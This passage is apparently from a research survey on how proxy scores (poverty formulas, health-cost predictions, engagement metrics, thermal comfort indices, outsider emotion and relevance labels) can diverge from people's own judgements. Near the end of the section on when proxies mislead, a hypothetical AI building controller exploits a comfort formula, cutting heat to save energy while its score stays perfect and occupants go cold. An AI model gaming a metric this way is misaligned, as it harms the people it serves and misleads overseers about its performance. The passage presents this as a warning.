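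For community targeting here, a village assembly chose three committees of five people each: local leaders, women who weren't leaders, and a mixed group of non-leaders. Each committee separately placed cards on a coloured board according to how well each household could meet its needs throughout the year. The final ranking averaged the three committees' scores, leaving out any score far from the other two.

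About 85% of the households surveyed before selection were below the national poverty line, but the programme could pay only 43% of households. Of the households the proxy means test picked, 93% were poor, compared with 85% of those the committees picked and 85% of those the committees turned down. But the committees' picks owned fewer assets and animals and had less food in store than other households in the same villages, so the committees weren't choosing at random.

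The proxy means test also matched people's judgements about as well as the committees did, unlike in Indonesia. Interviewers had asked households to rank one another and to say how satisfied they were with their own food, housing, health, education, clothing and income. According to neighbours' rankings, 62% of the households selected by the committees and 59% of those selected by the proxy means test were among the poorest 43%. According to households' views of themselves, the figures were 64% and 59%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The food formula scored somewhat lower, at 52% and 57%.

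Three to five months after the payments started, interviewers returned to 162 of the villages. Average satisfaction, again on a scale from 1 to 4, did not differ significantly between the methods. It differed much more between recipients, who averaged 3.7, and everyone else, who averaged 2.9. That gap was more than three times as large as the one between community ranking and the formula in Indonesia. An evaluator who surveyed only recipients would have found nearly universal approval for any of the three methods.

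The people who got nothing had clearer preferences about the method. Compared with those in committee villages, they were 7% more likely to want the same method used again if their village had used the proxy means test, and 11% more likely if it had used the food formula. Yet those in the proxy means test villages were also 12% more likely to say that the list included a household that wasn't poor. On average, then, they preferred the proxy means test to the committee even though they thought it led to more mistakes of this kind.

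One likely reason is that they didn't trust the committees. Nearly half of respondents (48%) thought committee members might try to benefit themselves, and the rankings show that some did. The mixed committee was 20 percentage points more likely to select its own members' households than other equally poor households, and the leaders' committee was 14 points more likely. The women's committee showed no significant bias. Averaging the three rankings reduced the advantage to about 8 points. Members' relatives did not benefit.

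The committees also lacked information. The average household was known to only 73% of the others in its village, and individual committees were more likely to leave out poor households that fewer people knew. Combining the three rankings removed this problem. In the journal version of *Efficiency, Legitimacy, and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, Premand and Schnitzer (2021) suggest that manipulation and imperfect information can explain why community targeting was not the most legitimate method.

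The proxy means test also handled recent shocks, such as droughts, illnesses and deaths, poorly. As the number of shocks a household reported rose by one standard deviation, its chance of wrongful exclusion rose by 5 percentage points more in proxy means test villages than in committee villages. For example, the test could wrongly exclude a family with a large house and a sick earner.

Public approval would have revealed almost none of this. Villagers met to check the lists before the first payments and confirmed more than 99% of the selected households under every method. Field reports suggested that people avoided disagreeing at these meetings. In the later interviews, 36% of respondents said the list included at least one household that wasn't poor, and 56% said it left out at least one poor household.

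Even when people answer honestly, the interview question measures something different from a list's accuracy against the national poverty line. Because 85% of households were poor and there was money for only 43%, a typical list had to leave out many poor households. Most of the 44% of people who reported no poor household left out must therefore have been wrong by the national poverty line, unless they were using a stricter idea of who counts as poor.

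Premand and Schnitzer also measured the effects of the money. Households chosen by the proxy means test improved more than those chosen by committees, both in food security (by 11%) and in how long their food stocks lasted. These comparisons are less reliable than the rest of the experiment, because the methods selected different kinds of households, which might have changed differently even without the money. The result is still relevant to a programme meant to reduce hunger, whichever method people prefer.

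### Why the two countries differed

The size of the payments may explain the difference. A household in Niger stood to gain about $480 over two years, compared with $3 in Indonesia, so committee members there had far more reason to favour themselves. Even $3 wasn't trivial in Indonesia, where more than 20 people died in a stampede in September 2008 when a wealthy local offered that amount as charity. Alatas and colleagues also warned that elites might learn to manipulate community targeting over time, which a one-off payment could not reveal.

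Letting only 15 villagers decide probably doesn't explain on its own why the method was less popular in Niger, because Indonesians were just as satisfied with restricted meetings as with open ones. How well people knew their neighbours may have mattered more, since the villages in Niger had about 170 households each, roughly three times as many as the Indonesian sub-villages.

Another difference is that most people in the Niger villages were about equally poor, so any ranking of households would look somewhat arbitrary. Schnitzer and Stoeffler (2021), in *Targeting for Social Safety Nets*, studied nine programmes in the Sahel and concluded that neither formulas nor community targeting did much to reduce poverty or food insecurity in poor, homogeneous places. Most of the schemes were no better than chance at finding households short of food.

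Premand and Schnitzer also suggest trust within communities and the way programmes explain their methods as possible causes. The two experiments differ in all these respects, so they can't show which difference was responsible. Varying the size of the payment or the make-up of the committees within one country would help. Until someone does that, the preference in Indonesia for letting communities choose recipients and the preference in Niger for a formula are equally weak evidence of what people elsewhere would prefer.

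### What a machine-learned poverty map is accurate about

Newer targeting systems replace some of the enumerators' visits with phone records and satellite images, which makes predictions faster and cheaper, but someone still has to choose the ground truth. The charity GiveDirectly reports that the phone-based system in Togo was no more likely than other methods to wrongly exclude women relative to men. "Wrongly" here depends on a reference such as consumption, and equal error rates against consumption do not guarantee that men and women would be equally likely to call their own exclusion a mistake. GiveDirectly also reports the researchers' warning that their results do not justify replacing proxy means tests or community targeting.

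In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) trained models to rank Sri Lanka's 13,985 smallest administrative divisions from poorest to richest. Their ground truth was an index of housing, utilities and possessions from the 2012 census. The quarter of divisions that the best model ranked poorest included 83% of the poorest quarter on the index. Picking the divisions that were darkest at night found 45%.

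The score of 83% depends partly on how the researchers tested the model. They held out whole groups of neighbouring divisions, so the model could learn less about a place from others nearby. With a random split, the score would have been about 4 points higher. A government mapping an area where it has no data should use the lower figure, and even that may be too high, because a held-out group can still resemble the group next to it.

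Neither figure measures how well the model finds people with low consumption. To see how much this matters, Algama and colleagues compared the asset index with official estimates of consumption poverty in 331 larger areas. The rank correlation was 0.65, and the index placed only 17 of the 25 areas with the most consumption poverty among its own poorest 25. The two sources share some census data, which may inflate their agreement.

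They did not grade the model directly against consumption poverty, but counting gives a range for how well it could have done. Suppose the model's 25 poorest areas include 21 of the index's 25, close to the 86% that Algama and colleagues report. Of the index's 25 areas, 17 are also among the 25 poorest by consumption and 8 are not. So at least 13 of the 21 shared areas must be among the poorest by consumption, and at most 17 can be. The model's other 4 areas might be too, so the model could have found anywhere from 13 to 21 of the 25 areas that were poorest by consumption.

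The asset index and consumption also agreed much less in the middle of the distribution. In the middle third, an area's two ranks differed by 28 percentile points on average, compared with 13 at the two ends. The asset index might be good enough for a small programme for the very poorest areas, but a programme that covered half the country would have its cutoff where the two measures disagree most.

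The model's errors were about 11% larger for divisions unlike their neighbours, such as a poor settlement surrounded by wealthier ones. Models that used only satellite and geographic data showed this pattern more strongly. The researchers suspect that these models smooth over local differences, but they haven't confirmed it.

None of these references includes residents' views of how poor they are, so the map has no score against their judgements. Researchers can also train a model on community rankings, and its score would then measure agreement with neighbours. A map of areas would still leave officials with the hardest decision, which is which households to pay in each selected division. A poor family in a division that looks comfortable from above gets nothing.

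## When does a good proxy score hide dissatisfaction?

A good proxy score can hide dissatisfaction when the proxy records something other than the construct it is meant to measure, when it records what people do instead of what they want, or when it describes an average person. The poverty formulas had the first problem because they included roofs and motorbikes but left out illness.

### Five sources of bias in a label

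Guerdan and colleagues use the term "target variable bias" for systematic differences between the outcome a decision-maker cares about and the label in the data. They identify five sources of it.

Outcome measurement error occurs when a label differs systematically from the construct it is meant to measure. For example, an employer who wants to predict job performance might use managers' reviews as labels. If managers give better reviews to the people they have lunch with, a model trained on those reviews will partly predict who has lunch with managers instead of who performs well.

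Intervention effects occur when past decisions changed the outcomes in the records. In the 1990s, a team including the computer scientist Rich Caruana trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, explains that doctors often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept more of them alive. The doctors wanted to know how likely each patient would be to die if everyone got the same care. The records didn't measure this, even though the hospitals had probably counted the deaths correctly.

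Selective labels occur when the outcome is visible only after one of the possible decisions. If a judge detains a defendant, the court can't find out whether he would have been re-arrested had he been released.

Selection bias occurs when past decisions depended on people's characteristics, leaving some groups over- or under-represented among the labelled cases. If judges jailed nearly everyone from one neighbourhood, a model would have few released people from there to learn from. Guerdan and colleagues cite evidence that re-arrest models perform worse for groups that courts historically denied bail.

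Confounding occurs when something missing from the data influences both the decision and the outcome. Suppose a judge releases a young man because his grandmother comes to the hearing and offers him a room. Her support also makes him less likely to be re-arrested, but the records don't include it. A model trained on those records will learn that young men with his record are safe to release, including those with nowhere to go.

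Outcome measurement error can affect any task. The other four arise only when the decision can change the outcome, as in bail and medical treatment. They don't arise when a model estimates the calories in a meal, because no decision changes the right answer.

In this framework, the correct target is whatever the decision-maker cares about. A label could therefore be free of all five biases and still be wrong by the standards of the people affected. For example, a hospital that only wanted to save money could find a perfect label for expected savings, but its patients would have no reason to care about those savings.

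### The proxy records something else: health spending

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra nursing attention and appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, hospitals use algorithms to decide which patients to consider. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used commercial tools. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

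The tool was meant to find patients with complex health needs. It used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with the actual costs, diagnoses and test results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

The tool predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. Among patients with the median score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

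But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. They had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8.

The tool missed this because hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest barriers that come with poverty, such as a lack of transport or childcare, as well as discrimination and distrust of doctors. Whatever the cause, a tool that predicts costs accurately will reproduce the gap.

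To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. These simulated swaps raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table shows what share of each outcome came from patients in each model's top 3%, and what share of those patients were Black.

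| Label used in training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ by less than 5 percentage points on every outcome, yet the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

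This is a problem for outcome cross-validation, a check that Guerdan and colleagues recommend. An evaluator trains a model on one proxy and tests it on other plausible proxies, and a good result is some evidence that the first proxy is suitable. The model trained on total costs would have done reasonably well on this check. It even captured slightly more of the avoidable costs than the model trained on chronic conditions did. The check reveals the problem only if the evaluator also compares results across groups.

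*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that conventional validity tests would have approved cost as a label. That seems too pessimistic, since Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the score with ordinary health records, separately by race. This comparison may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels.

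Doctors made the final enrolment decisions for many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have made it 18.3%. Patients were even less able to object, since many people don't know that such scores exist. A hospital might therefore get few complaints however many sick patients it passed over.

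The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to replace the cost label with an index of predicted health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Both the old and new labels came from records. A chronic condition appears in records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so if Black patients saw doctors less often, the true gap may be larger than the study found. Nobody asked the patients how ill they felt, as researchers later did for knee pain, or whether they wanted a place in the programme. The study shows that a good score hid unmet need. Patients who knew this would probably be dissatisfied, but the study didn't measure dissatisfaction.

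### The proxy records what people do: social media feeds

Social media companies mostly rank posts by how likely a user is to engage with them, for example by liking, replying or lingering. One reason is the volume of posts. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* reports that people post about 400 million times a day on Twitter (now X), and that a user reads only a few hundred posts. Companies that sell advertising want to keep people entertained, but they can't choose the next post from that goal alone, so they use predictions such as how likely the user is to reply.

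Engagement is what economists call a revealed preference, meaning behaviour taken as evidence of what a person wants. But people also stop to look at things they would prefer not to see. To find out how much this matters, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what Twitter's algorithm showed people with what those people said they wanted (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*).

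In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for them and hid the tweets while it did so. Milli and colleagues also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and judged these outcomes by saying, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

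Overall, people rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological list. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological list's political tweets. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents.

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological list. A company that graded the algorithm by time spent would therefore consider it a clear success, even though users found it almost no better overall and worse for political content.

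The decline was modest, and on average people did not prefer the chronological list, so the results don't support the stronger claim that engagement ranking gives people a feed they hate. But the average is also misleading, because an evaluator who asked users about every tweet and reported only that number would have missed the problem with politics.

The researchers also simulated a feed that followed people's answers, by picking the ten tweets each user rated highest out of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but it was less partisan mainly because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents. It also cut hostility towards the user's own side but left hostility towards the other side about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the new feed greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more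 tweets from their own side.

The simulation had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so it can't show what a platform could do with its full supply. People might welcome civil tweets from opponents if there were more of them. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets in a row may have tired them.

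More recent experiments have found similar gaps. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young adults curate their own news feeds and compared these with a feed designed to maximise engagement. The curated feeds overlapped with the engagement feed less than randomly generated feeds did. This is hard to explain if engagement is just a noisy measure of what people want, because noise would reduce the overlap towards the random level but not below it. Participants also said that they preferred high-quality sources, but they didn't engage with them more.

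Participants had said they wanted a range of political views, and the curated feeds contained about as much content from the other political side as the engagement feed did. This suggests that Milli and colleagues' worry about one-sided feeds applies less generally.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (August 2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They labelled the basic human values that posts expressed and examined which posts X amplified. They attribute the mismatch between the values in amplified posts and users' stated values to tensions within engagement. If they are right, a model that predicted engagement perfectly would still produce this mismatch.

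Asking people what they want doesn't always produce a feed they like, and how researchers ask evidently matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed based on an interview with them, 29% preferred a baseline feed that ignored their answers, and 23% had no preference. When participants used a structured manual process instead, 33% preferred the resulting feed and 28% preferred the baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

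### The proxy describes an average: thermal comfort

A system that heats and cools a building needs some definition of comfort. Engineers often use a formula called the predicted mean vote so they don't have to keep asking the occupants. An evaluator could grade an AI controller by how close it keeps the formula's output to "neutral" without asking anyone in the building how they feel.

According to *A dataset from a coordinated multi-site laboratory study investigating the Hue-Heat-Hypothesis*, the researcher Fanger developed the formula in the 1970s from experiments in climate chambers, changing one factor at a time. It has six inputs: air temperature, the radiant temperature of the surroundings, humidity, air speed, how active people are, and what they are wearing. It predicts a group's average vote on a seven-point scale from cold to hot. Two major building standards, ASHRAE 55 and ISO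 7730, include it.

An occupant's vote on the same scale is their own judgement of their condition. *Longitudinal monitoring of twenty homes reveals spatiotemporal dynamics* compared residents' votes with the formula's predictions from thermostat and sensor readings. When temperatures were steady, the average error was close to zero, but the errors had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the errors followed a bell curve, the formula would come within half a point of a person's vote only about 26% of the time, and within one point about half the time.

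So the formula can be right about the average and wrong about most people. For $n$ people in a room with votes $v_i$ and average vote $\bar{v}$, the average squared error of a single prediction $p$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p - v_i)^2 = (p - \bar{v})^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v_i - \bar{v})^2.$$

A perfect prediction of the average reduces the first term to zero. The second term measures how much people differ, and no prediction of the average can reduce it. If five people in an office feel warm (+2) and five feel cool (−2), the average vote is neutral even though nobody is comfortable.

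Differences between people explain only part of the spread in the twenty homes. The same person can feel different on different days, and researchers usually have to estimate some of the inputs. For example, *Thermal comfort in relation to housing and tuberculosis status*, which involved home visits in Indonesia, estimated people's metabolic rate from whether they were sitting, walking or sleeping.

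Still, a spread of this size can mean that many people are uncomfortable. If a controller kept the predicted vote at neutral and people's actual votes were centred there with a standard deviation of 1.5, about 32% of votes would be "cool" or colder, or "warm" or hotter. *Personal comfort models based on a 6‐month experiment* cites a survey in which about 40% of 90,000 occupants of North American buildings were dissatisfied with the temperature or other thermal conditions. Some of them may have had broken radiators, so the survey doesn't directly test the formula.

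Fanger knew that people differ. *Field Study on Indoor Thermal Environments of Monastic Houses* describes a companion index that predicts the percentage of people who will be dissatisfied. But it uses the same six inputs, so it predicts the same percentage for any two offices with the same readings, clothing and activity, even if one is full of people who always feel cold. It also doesn't identify which people are dissatisfied.

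The formula can also err in the other direction. *Using Upper Extremity Skin Temperatures to Assess Thermal Comfort in Office Buildings* found that office workers in Changsha, China, felt less warm in warm conditions and less cold in cool ones than the formula predicted. They had probably adapted to the conditions. A controller that followed the formula might turn on the air conditioning for people who were already comfortable, and an evaluator who used it would give the office a bad comfort score that its occupants disagreed with.

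Researchers have started to build personal comfort models, which predict how one person will feel, partly from wearable device data. These could remove much of the error for that person, but whoever sets an office's only thermostat would still have to choose between the five people who are warm and the five who are cool.

### When a proxy score doesn't mislead

A proxy score is a reasonable guide to people's judgements if the proxy is close to what they care about, its errors are unrelated to who people are and what the system does, and nobody is optimising it. Even when these conditions hold, people may be dissatisfied. In Indonesia, satisfaction seemed to depend partly on who had drawn up the list.

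How closely a proxy must match people's judgements depends on the decision. The predicted mean vote may be good enough for comparing average comfort in two buildings, but it doesn't help find a desk for someone who is always cold. Time spent on Twitter was a tolerable guide to users' opinions of tweets overall, but a bad guide to their opinions of political tweets. Health spending tracks health because sicker patients usually cost more, but a hospital that uses it to rank patients for a few places will favour those who can get care more easily.

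Even a very close proxy can fail if its errors depend on the system's choices or on the people it serves. The pneumonia model was trained on actual deaths, and few outcomes matter more to patients. It could still have led hospitals to send home patients with asthma because their death rate was low, even though that rate depended on intensive care they would not have received at home.

Random errors in a proxy tend to leave the best system ranked first, but the errors in these cases were systematic. When health spending was the proxy, the errors depended on race. On Twitter, engagement and users' wishes diverged mostly on political tweets, and the algorithm controls how many of those tweets people see. In Changsha, the error depended on the office temperature, which the controller sets.

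The twenty homes came closest to meeting this condition, but only when temperatures were steady. When temperatures drifted faster in one direction, the average error was no longer zero. A controller that raised and lowered temperatures to save electricity would spend more time in conditions where the formula is biased.

Optimisation made less difference in the hospital than on Twitter because the hospital tool only predicted costs, and predicting a patient's costs doesn't raise them. Developers could still do harm by choosing the model with the best score. Of the three experimental models, the one that captured the most costs also put the fewest Black patients in its top group. Changing the label removed most of this bias without a new statistical technique.

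A feed algorithm changes the behaviour it measures. People who see angry tweets spread may write more of them, and users tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. Over time, both effects change the chronological list too. Milli and colleagues compared the algorithmic and chronological lists at a single point in time, so they may have underestimated the algorithm's effect. Time spent can keep rising while people like the content less, much as in the surrogate paradox.

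The comfort formula would be easy to exploit even without any change in behaviour. Suppose a building manager tells an AI controller that everyone wears a thick jumper in winter, and rewards it for saving energy while keeping the predicted vote at neutral. The controller can then lower the heating until the room suits someone in a thick jumper, and its comfort score stays perfect even though the people in thin shirts are cold.

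## Whose judgement should supply the labels?

Experts, annotators and language models can stand in for the people concerned when outsiders can observe most of what is being judged. Researchers can check whether this substitution works by comparing some of the outsiders' labels with labels from the people themselves. A first-party label comes from the person concerned, such as an author who says what emotion her own post expresses, while a third-party label comes from an outside annotator, expert or model. Developers of systems that recognise emotions in text have mostly relied on third-party labels, and few researchers have checked them.

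### Reading other people's emotions

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran such a check on social media posts. They recruited 123 American users, who sent in screenshots of posts they had written in the past year and chose every emotion each post expressed from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". This produced 729 posts. Six paid annotators, from a pool of 399, then labelled each post using the same list. Three shared the user's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received the same screenshots and similar instructions. The researchers combined the labels by majority vote, separately for annotators and for models.

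They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

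Suppose authors mark joy in 20 of 100 posts, and an annotator also marks it in 20, but only 8 are the same posts. The two agree on those 8 and on the 68 posts that neither marked, so $p_o$ is 76%. But chance alone would give 68%, so kappa is only 0.25.

In the study, kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion and who was labelling. Even at 0.45, the annotator in the example would have found only about 11 of the 20 joyful posts.

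The models did better than the human annotators on most emotions, though annotators who shared the author's background matched or beat them on grief, sadness and curiosity. Averaged across emotions, the models found 50% of the cases that authors had marked, compared with 29% for annotators of the same background and 24% for other annotators. But when the models marked an emotion, the author had also marked it 38% of the time, the same rate as for annotators of the same background. So the models' lead came mainly from marking emotions more often. The models' majority vote labelled 0.1% of posts neutral, while authors labelled 6% neutral.

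Some mismatches were between similar emotions, such as joy and excitement. Merging the 28 labels into seven broad groups helped, but the models still identified only 61% of the authors' emotions, and annotators of the same background identified only 41%.

Agreement between labellers was a poor guide to their accuracy. The five models all agreed on 84% of decisions about whether a post expressed an emotion, and the human annotators all agreed on 70%. An evaluator without the post writers' own labels could easily have mistaken the models' consistency for accuracy.

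Labellers of every kind did well when a post contained a phrase like "thank you" or the word "happy". They did badly on posts such as "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which its author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race barely helped.

The authors' labels can also be questioned. Two of the researchers thought the post could not reasonably justify 9% of them, but they kept these labels because nobody can check an author's inner state from outside. The researchers also asked which emotions a post expressed, and an author can feel something her post doesn't express. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might do better, but they would still have to guess at whatever the author left out.

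*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) found a similar gap in customer service. Its 179 participants chatted with what they believed was an automated agent, but human operators wrote the replies and steered each conversation towards a positive, neutral or negative ending. Participants' reports of their own emotions differed notably from outside labels, and the two matched best for neutral, gratitude and anger.

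Customers tend to state gratitude and anger openly, which fits the pattern in the social media posts. Neutral was one of the hardest labels in those posts, but outsiders may have found it easier to recognise in customer messages because most of them are neutral. Participants reported afterwards, and only on their first conversation, so their reports cover about one in twelve of the 2,148 dialogues. A company that used outsiders' labels to measure how its customers feel would probably notice the angry ones but miss some who were quietly disappointed.

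### What patients' pain reports added to an X-ray

Doctors often grade knee osteoarthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. In the United States, Black patients and patients with lower incomes or less education report more knee pain than others, and the difference shrinks only slightly when researchers compare people whose X-rays show equally severe disease. Either the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the grade misses something inside it.

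*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) describes a 2021 study in which Pierson and colleagues trained a model to predict pain from X-rays of a diverse group of patients, 20% of them Black. The labels were the patients' own judgements of their condition, from a questionnaire about pain during activities such as stretching the knee.

Researchers calculate how much of a gap a measure explains by checking how far the gap shrinks among patients with the same score on that measure. Suppose, as an invented example, that Black patients report 10 points more pain than other patients on average, but 8 points more than other patients with the same grade. The grade then explains 20% of the gap. If the difference is 5 points among patients with the same model score, the model explains 50%. In the real study, the standard grade explained a small fraction of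 the racial and social gaps in pain, and the model explained much more.

This suggests that the grade left out information in the X-rays about the extra pain. One possible reason is that doctors developed the grade decades ago among white British patients, whose bodies and lives may have differed from those of Americans today.

But the result doesn't show that radiologists were misreading the X-rays, because they were grading visible signs of disease, while the model had learned from the same kind of pain reports that the researchers used to test it. It also doesn't show what causes the pain. Grote and Keeling point out that Pierson and colleagues assumed the cause was in the knee without giving a causal explanation, and it is hard to tell which features of an X-ray the model relies on.

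A doctor can ask a patient how much their knee hurts, but predicting pain from an X-ray is still useful because the X-ray's grade influences who is offered surgery. A score that reflects patients' pain might make more Black patients eligible for surgery instead of opioids. To find out whether surgery would relieve their pain, researchers would need to follow up the patients who have the operation.

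### Letting searchers choose the labellers

A search engine's developers need to know which results are relevant, and they usually pay strangers to judge this. Someone who types the name of a bank may want to log in to her account, but an annotator who doesn't realise this might rate a news article about the bank above the login page. Hiring more annotators with the same misunderstanding won't correct the error.

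*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) describes how Microsoft used searchers' own judgements to choose a labeller for its search engine, Bing. Searchers explained what they were looking for and tagged at least two results as good, neutral or bad, at or near the time of the search. Microsoft turned these tags into about 2.5 million pairs in which the searcher preferred one result to the other. It then graded outside labellers, both human and machine, by how often they put the preferred result first, and used the grades to choose a language model and the wording of its instructions. The chosen model could then label far more results than the searchers had.

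The table shows how the labellers compared with typical crowd workers.

| Labeller | Accuracy against searchers' labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | baseline | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | 19% higher | 5 times |
| Microsoft employees | 24% higher | 8 times |
| GPT-4 | 28% higher | one twentieth |

These are Microsoft's own figures, and they don't include the crowd workers' baseline accuracy. If typical crowd workers judged 60% of pairs correctly, GPT-4 would judge about 77% correctly, but if they judged 75% correctly, it would judge about 96% correctly. The searchers were largely Microsoft employees and contractors, with some members of the public, so their needs may not be typical.

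An experiment with public data shows why a language model's labels should be checked this way. Thomas and colleagues gave GPT-4 32 versions of the same labelling task and compared its answers with those of the expert assessors who had written the search topics. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. When they reworded the best version in 42 ways, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, with no obvious reason why some wordings worked better. In an earlier study, kappa between two groups of trained human assessors was 0.52.

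The wording that did best on half of the documents beat the original on the other half in 989 of 1,000 random splits, so the choice of wording carried over to new documents. Li and colleagues used one set of instructions for emotions, apart from a version that added demographics, so choosing between several might have raised their models' scores. But better instructions couldn't have supplied what was missing from the posts. Bing's test cases included a description of what the searcher wanted, and Thomas and colleagues expect labels to be less accurate without one.

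They also warn that a search engine tuned to a model's labels might learn the model's quirks instead of becoming more useful. They saw no sign of this at the time, and retraining parts of Bing's ranking system on the labels produced about six months' worth of improvement in one step.

Other researchers have since taken up the approach. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) cites UMBRELA, a 2024 open-source reproduction of Bing's labeller, and *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (2024) cites a large-scale study of relevance labels from language models. Anyone who uses the labeller for a different kind of search, such as looking through medical records, still needs labels from the people who do that kind of search.

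### When a majority label contradicts most annotators

Readers of an insulting comment under a news story may disagree about whether it is toxic. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) attributes disagreement to the annotator, the data and the context. The usual practice, according to *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), is to collect several labels for each example and combine them into one. The combined label can misrepresent the judgements of most of the people who labelled the example.

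| Annotator | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | toxic | fine | fine |
| Ben | fine | toxic | fine |
| Cara | fine | fine | toxic |
| Dev | toxic | toxic | toxic |
| Ella | toxic | toxic | toxic |
| **Majority** | toxic | toxic | toxic |

A system that calls all three comments toxic is 100% accurate against the majority labels, yet Ana, Ben and Cara, three of the five annotators, each disagree with it about two of the three comments. With more than two possible labels, most annotators can disagree with the winning label even on a single comment. If 40% call a comment toxic, 30% call it fine and 30% are unsure, "toxic" wins although 60% of annotators didn't choose it.

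In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) propose grading a system against individual opinions instead. Some disagreement comes from carelessness, so they first try to remove that part. They then grade against each annotator's primary label, the one that person would give most often if asked about the same comment many times.

The first step is to estimate how often people depart from their primary label. Many datasets show some annotators the same item twice to check that they are paying attention. If an annotator departs from her primary label with probability $p$ each time, independently, her two answers will differ with probability

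$$r = 2p(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2r}}{2}.$$

In a set of 1.8 million online comments collected by Jigsaw, a unit of Google, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic. This gives a $p$ of about 0.176.

The next step is to correct the split of opinion. If a share $q$ of annotators chose one of two labels, the estimated share for whom it is the primary label is

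$$q^* = \frac{q - p}{1 - 2p}.$$

If six annotators call a comment toxic and four call it fine, the method changes the split from 60–40 to about 65–35. (The paper's example gives 54% toxic and 28% fine, with 18% set aside as noise, which is nearly the same ratio of toxic to fine.) If $q$ is smaller than $p$, the method sets that label's share to zero and treats everyone who chose it as having made a mistake, so it can discard a lone annotator's sincere objection to a comment.

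Finally, the researchers draw ten labels per comment from the corrected split and compare the system's answer with each. They tested a model with a popular design from a public competition. ROC AUC is roughly the chance that a system scores a toxic comment higher than an acceptable one, so guessing gives 0.5. The model's ROC AUC was 0.973 against majority labels but 0.726 against the corrected individual labels. It flagged 83% of the comments that the majority called toxic, but matched only 50% of individual judgements that a comment was toxic.

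The majority label here is itself a proxy for individual opinions, so a better model would not have solved this problem. Gordon and colleagues calculated that, when scored against individual judgements, a system that reproduced every majority label would have a ROC AUC of only 0.734. It would catch 49% of individual "toxic" judgements, because in the other cases the majority considered the comment acceptable. The paper's headline fall in ROC AUC, from 0.95 to 0.73, compares the best published score with the score of this hypothetical system.

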